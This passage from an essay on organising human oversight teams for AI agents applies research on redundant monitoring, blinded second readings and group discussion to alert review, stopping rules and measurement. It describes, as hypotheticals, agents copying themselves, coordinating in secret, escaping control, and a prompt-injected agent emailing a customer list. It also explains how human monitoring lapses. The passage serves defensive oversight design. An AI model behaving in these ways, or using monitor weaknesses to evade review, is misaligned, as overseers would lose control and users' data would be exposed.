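Holding people individually accountable seems to help. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), people who shared a monitoring task and expected only a team result found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and pairs did no better than one person. When people expected feedback on their own performance, they did about as well as those working alone, and pairs outperformed one person. An oversight team that uses two readers should record each reader's verdict separately.

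Pairs can also do well without individual feedback. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024), people searched blurry images for a rare letter E among Fs. They believed they were working alone or as the first or second inspector in a pair. In one experiment, inspectors couldn't see their partner's marks. In the other, second inspectors saw marks they thought came from the first. The table compares pairs in these experiments and in the chemical plant with what two independent people would achieve at the solo rate.

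| Task | One person alone | Two such people, if independent | Actual pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking the plant's controller, of 144 decisions | 112 | 137 | 125 |
| Finding letters without seeing a partner's marks, of 9 | 3.6 | 5.7 | 6.4 |
| Finding letters after earlier marks from a "partner", of 9 | 3.2 | 5.3 | 6.1 |

Cymek suggests that workload may explain the difference, because participants in the plant had two other tasks and those searching for letters had none. If so, oversight teams may see more loafing during incidents, when they most want a second person checking.

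### Does it help to see the first verdict?

Second inspectors who saw marks supposedly made by a colleague worked faster and were more reluctant to add their own. They spent 7.0 seconds on each image and raised an average of 0.4 false alarms, compared with 8.9 seconds and 3.8 false alarms for first inspectors. The marks were correct for the first three-quarters of the session and then stopped. After that, second inspectors found about as many letters as people working alone.

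A reliable machine may weaken human checking more. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, had 42 students look for defects on circuit boards. Some students saw marks that they believed a robot had made when it inspected the boards first. When the robot missed five defects, these students found 3.3 of them on average, while students working alone found 4.2. Both groups spent about the same time on each board and uncovered about as much of it. The students with the robot seem to have looked at defects without noticing them, and a manager who tracked only review times would not have seen a problem.

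Skitka found an even larger effect in another experiment, with 80 students. Those with an automated aid missed, on average, 2.4 of the six events it failed to announce, while those without one missed 0.2 of the same six. Those with the aid still responded correctly to more of the 100 events overall (89 against 84). A monitor can therefore be worth having even if it makes people worse at catching what it misses.

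Hiding the first reviewer's verdict from the second is the obvious remedy, and breast screening provides a large test of it. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* used data on 1,119,191 women in England. When the first reader wanted to recall a woman, the second was more likely to agree if they could see that verdict. Because disagreements went to arbitration, this agreement also removed a chance to correct a false alarm. Hiding the verdict lowered the odds of recall by about 8%, with no clear change in the number of cancers found. The main benefit was fewer false alarms, which oversight teams would also welcome.

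Requiring two checks doesn't guarantee that they will be independent. In *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, nurses were observed double-checking medicines over 90% of the time, but only about 1% of the checks were fully independent. In most checks, the first nurse's information or behaviour influenced the second nurse, and these checks did not significantly reduce medication errors. According to *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, nurses on children's wards lacked the time and staff for independent checks and often thought them unnecessary. One said of an unchanged dose, "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". An oversight team would probably react the same way if it had to double-check every routine backup, so it should save second checks for alerts where a miss would be serious.

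### When the team talks it over

Discussion can spread one person's fear to the whole team. Jagiello and Hills (2018) had people pass balanced information from person to person. The messages became more negative with each retelling, more so for nuclear power, which people dread, than for food additives. Showing people the original information again did little to correct this. An oversight team can talk back and forth and check the logs, which may help, but its members also see the same frightening alerts every day.

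Groups also tend to discuss what everyone already knows. In a 1985 experiment by Stasser and Titus, groups of four students chose among three candidates for student president. When every member had all the information, 83% of groups chose the strongest candidate, but fewer than a quarter did when the facts in that candidate's favour were split among the members. Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) reviewed 65 studies of this kind and found that groups with divided information were about eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups with full information.

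One reviewer may see an agent leave an odd note, another may see it scan the network, and a third may see it request a new password. Each event looks harmless alone. If the reviewers discuss only the scan, which all of them have heard about, they may never connect the three events. A shared log of everything known about the agent would help more than a longer meeting.

Having reviewers write down their estimates before talking could help with both problems. Suppose two reviewers put the chance that an agent is copying itself at 1 in 1,000, and a third puts it at 1 in 50. The third may be frightened, or may know that the same agent tried something similar last week. If the third speaks first, the others may move towards 1 in 50. If everyone writes a number first, the team can see the disagreement and ask what the third reviewer knows.

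### Four ways to divide the work

| Arrangement | Failure it reduces | Failure it creates |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone watches everything | One person's lapse lets a danger through | People duplicate work, leave checks to each other and chase the same vivid alert |
| Each person owns a class of risk | Frightening alerts crowd out dull ones | A danger falls between two owners |
| One person triages for all | People duplicate work or order alerts inconsistently | One person's mistake hides a danger from everyone |
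| A separate reader sees cases without the first verdict | A reader copies a colleague's mistake | The team opens fewer alerts and has to settle more disagreements |

Giving each person a class of risk means that somebody always has to look at the dull alerts. But some classes will produce more alerts than others. If three classes produce 120, 60 and 29 alerts a day and each of the three owners can review 48, the team reviews 125 a day instead of 144, unless the third owner helps the others after finishing.

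Gaps between owners are harder to see. Suppose a user gives an agent a document with hidden instructions, and the agent emails a customer list to a stranger. The person who watches users sees somebody sharing an ordinary document, and the person who watches agents sees an agent following its user's document. Either might assume the other is handling it. When Gaube and colleagues applied their oversight framework to hiring, they found a similar risk that responsibility would be unclear between two officially appointed overseers. A simple rule is that whoever opens an alert owns it until somebody else accepts it.

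One triager can spend half a minute on each of the 209 alerts in under two hours, about the time 10 full reviews take. This is worthwhile if the ranking is much better than chance. But if the triager ranks 30% of real dangers at the bottom, the other two team members will miss them, however careful they are, unless they sometimes open low-ranked alerts.

A small team would probably do best to combine these, with owners for each class, one triager a day to order the combined queue, and blind second readings for the few alerts that could involve the most harm. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* describes a useful model for those second readings, the European standard in which two readers examine each mammogram and a third decides when they disagree. Reporting systems in the United Kingdom let second readers see the first reader's verdict, but an oversight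 team's software could hide it until the second reader has recorded their own.

### Rotation and reserved time

Rotating people between tasks could limit the decline that comes with a long watch, though how much it helps probably depends on the work. People searching for letters in Cymek's first experiment sped up from 8.8 to 6.9 seconds per image over about an hour but didn't find significantly fewer letters. In the English screening trial, which Taylor-Phillips and colleagues reported in 2016, some second readers read the mammograms in a different order from the first reader, so that the two wouldn't both be tired when they reached the same woman. Cancer detection was almost the same either way (0.88% against 0.87%). By contrast, Anthropic's testers blocked far fewer dangerous commands after 50 prompts. Rotation and breaks therefore seem more promising for people approving a rapid stream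 of commands than for people who spend ten minutes on each case.

Rotation also takes time and can lose information. If all three people change tasks three times a shift and spend five minutes on each handover, the team loses enough time for four to five reviews. If an owner leaves without mentioning an odd pattern, the next owner has to rediscover it. Changing owners every few weeks would spread knowledge with fewer handovers, and people could still take short breaks during the day.

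Some risks need reserved time because they produce few alerts. If no monitor looks for secret coordination between agents, a team that only works through its alert queue will spend no time on it. The risk's owner could spend an hour a week reading agents' messages to each other instead of reviewing six alerts. Six reviews of alerts about exposed customer records would avert 30 units of loss if they were fully effective, using the earlier expected loss of 5 units each. If secret coordination would cause a loss of 1,000 units, the hour of reading is worth more when its chance of preventing that loss is over 3%. Nobody will know that chance precisely, so the team should reconsider the hour after a few months. Finding nothing is weak evidence of safety, but two unexplained message boards would be a good reason to reserve more time.

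### Agreeing when to stop

Reviewers also need to know when to stop investigating, so that one frightening alert doesn't take up four hours. A team could agree that nobody spends more than 30 minutes on an alert unless a colleague who hasn't worked on it approves. Continuing for another three and a half hours would mean giving up 21 other reviews, which together would catch about 0.6 real dangers. The colleague can ask whether the investigation is likely to prevent more harm than those reviews would. Saying no is easier if the team set the limit before anyone became worried about a particular agent.

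Rules for stopping an AI system need more care, because they affect both how many dangers the team misses and how many harmless cases it stops. Suppose two reviewers work independently, and each misses 30% of dangers and wrongly calls 10% of harmless cases dangerous. If either can stop the system alone, the team misses 9% of dangers and stops 19% of harmless cases. If both must agree, it misses 51% of dangers but stops only 1% of harmless cases.

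Any reviewer should be able to pause one agent, because a mistaken pause does little harm and the team can undo it. Shutting down every agent could require two people, as long as either of them can pause suspicious agents in the meantime. Restarting after a serious alert should also require two people, so that one tired person can't approve it alone. OpenAI similarly defaults to caution by pausing a test unless staff can clear a severe alert within 30 minutes.

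This authority has to exist in practice. Gaube and colleagues warn that poorly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do so. Rank can weaken even formal authority. Cymek cites interviews in which health workers described a tendency to defer to senior colleagues when double-checking medicines. A junior reviewer who has to persuade a director before pausing a test may wait for stronger evidence than the written rule requires. The team could test this with a drill in which the most junior person on shift has to pause a harmless test agent without asking anyone.

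### What should the team measure?

A team learns most from the planted test alerts it misses when it breaks them down by type of danger. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, hospital staff prepared and gave a drug in a simulation with planted errors. They found or avoided a median of 6 out of 8 hazards, but while 95% drew up the right volume, only 55% noticed a documented allergy, and the median participant performed only 1 of the 7 steps in a double-check. Similarly, an oversight team might catch nearly every planted self-copying agent and miss most planted data leaks. Splitting the tests this way leaves fewer of each type, so reliable miss rates will take longer to collect.

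The team can also compare the time it spends on each class of risk with the harm it expects from that class. A month's log might look like this.

| Class of risk | Share of review time | Share of expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| Agents escaping control | 45% | 10% |
| Users planning violence | 25% | 20% |
| Exposed data | 20% | 40% |
| Deleted data | 10% | 30% |

The split should depend on how much harm another hour on each risk would prevent, so the two columns don't need to match. Deleted data, for example, may need little time because a reviewer can pause the agent and check the backups in two minutes. The team could move a few hours from escaping agents to exposed data for a month and see whether it finds more serious problems. Conklin and colleagues propose a related measure, the number of dangers caught per unit of review capacity, along with how long cases take to close.

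A team can learn from overturned decisions which kinds of alert it dismisses too easily. Suppose second readers re-examine 14 dismissed alerts per shift, or 420 over 30 shifts, without seeing the first reader's reasons. If first readers miss 30% of dangers, five or six of the 420 should be real, and the second readers should catch about four. They would also object to about 41 harmless alerts if they wrongly flag 10%, so a third person has to settle the disagreements before the team counts anything as a mistake. If the team overturns no decisions, a manager should first check whether the second readers could see the original verdicts.
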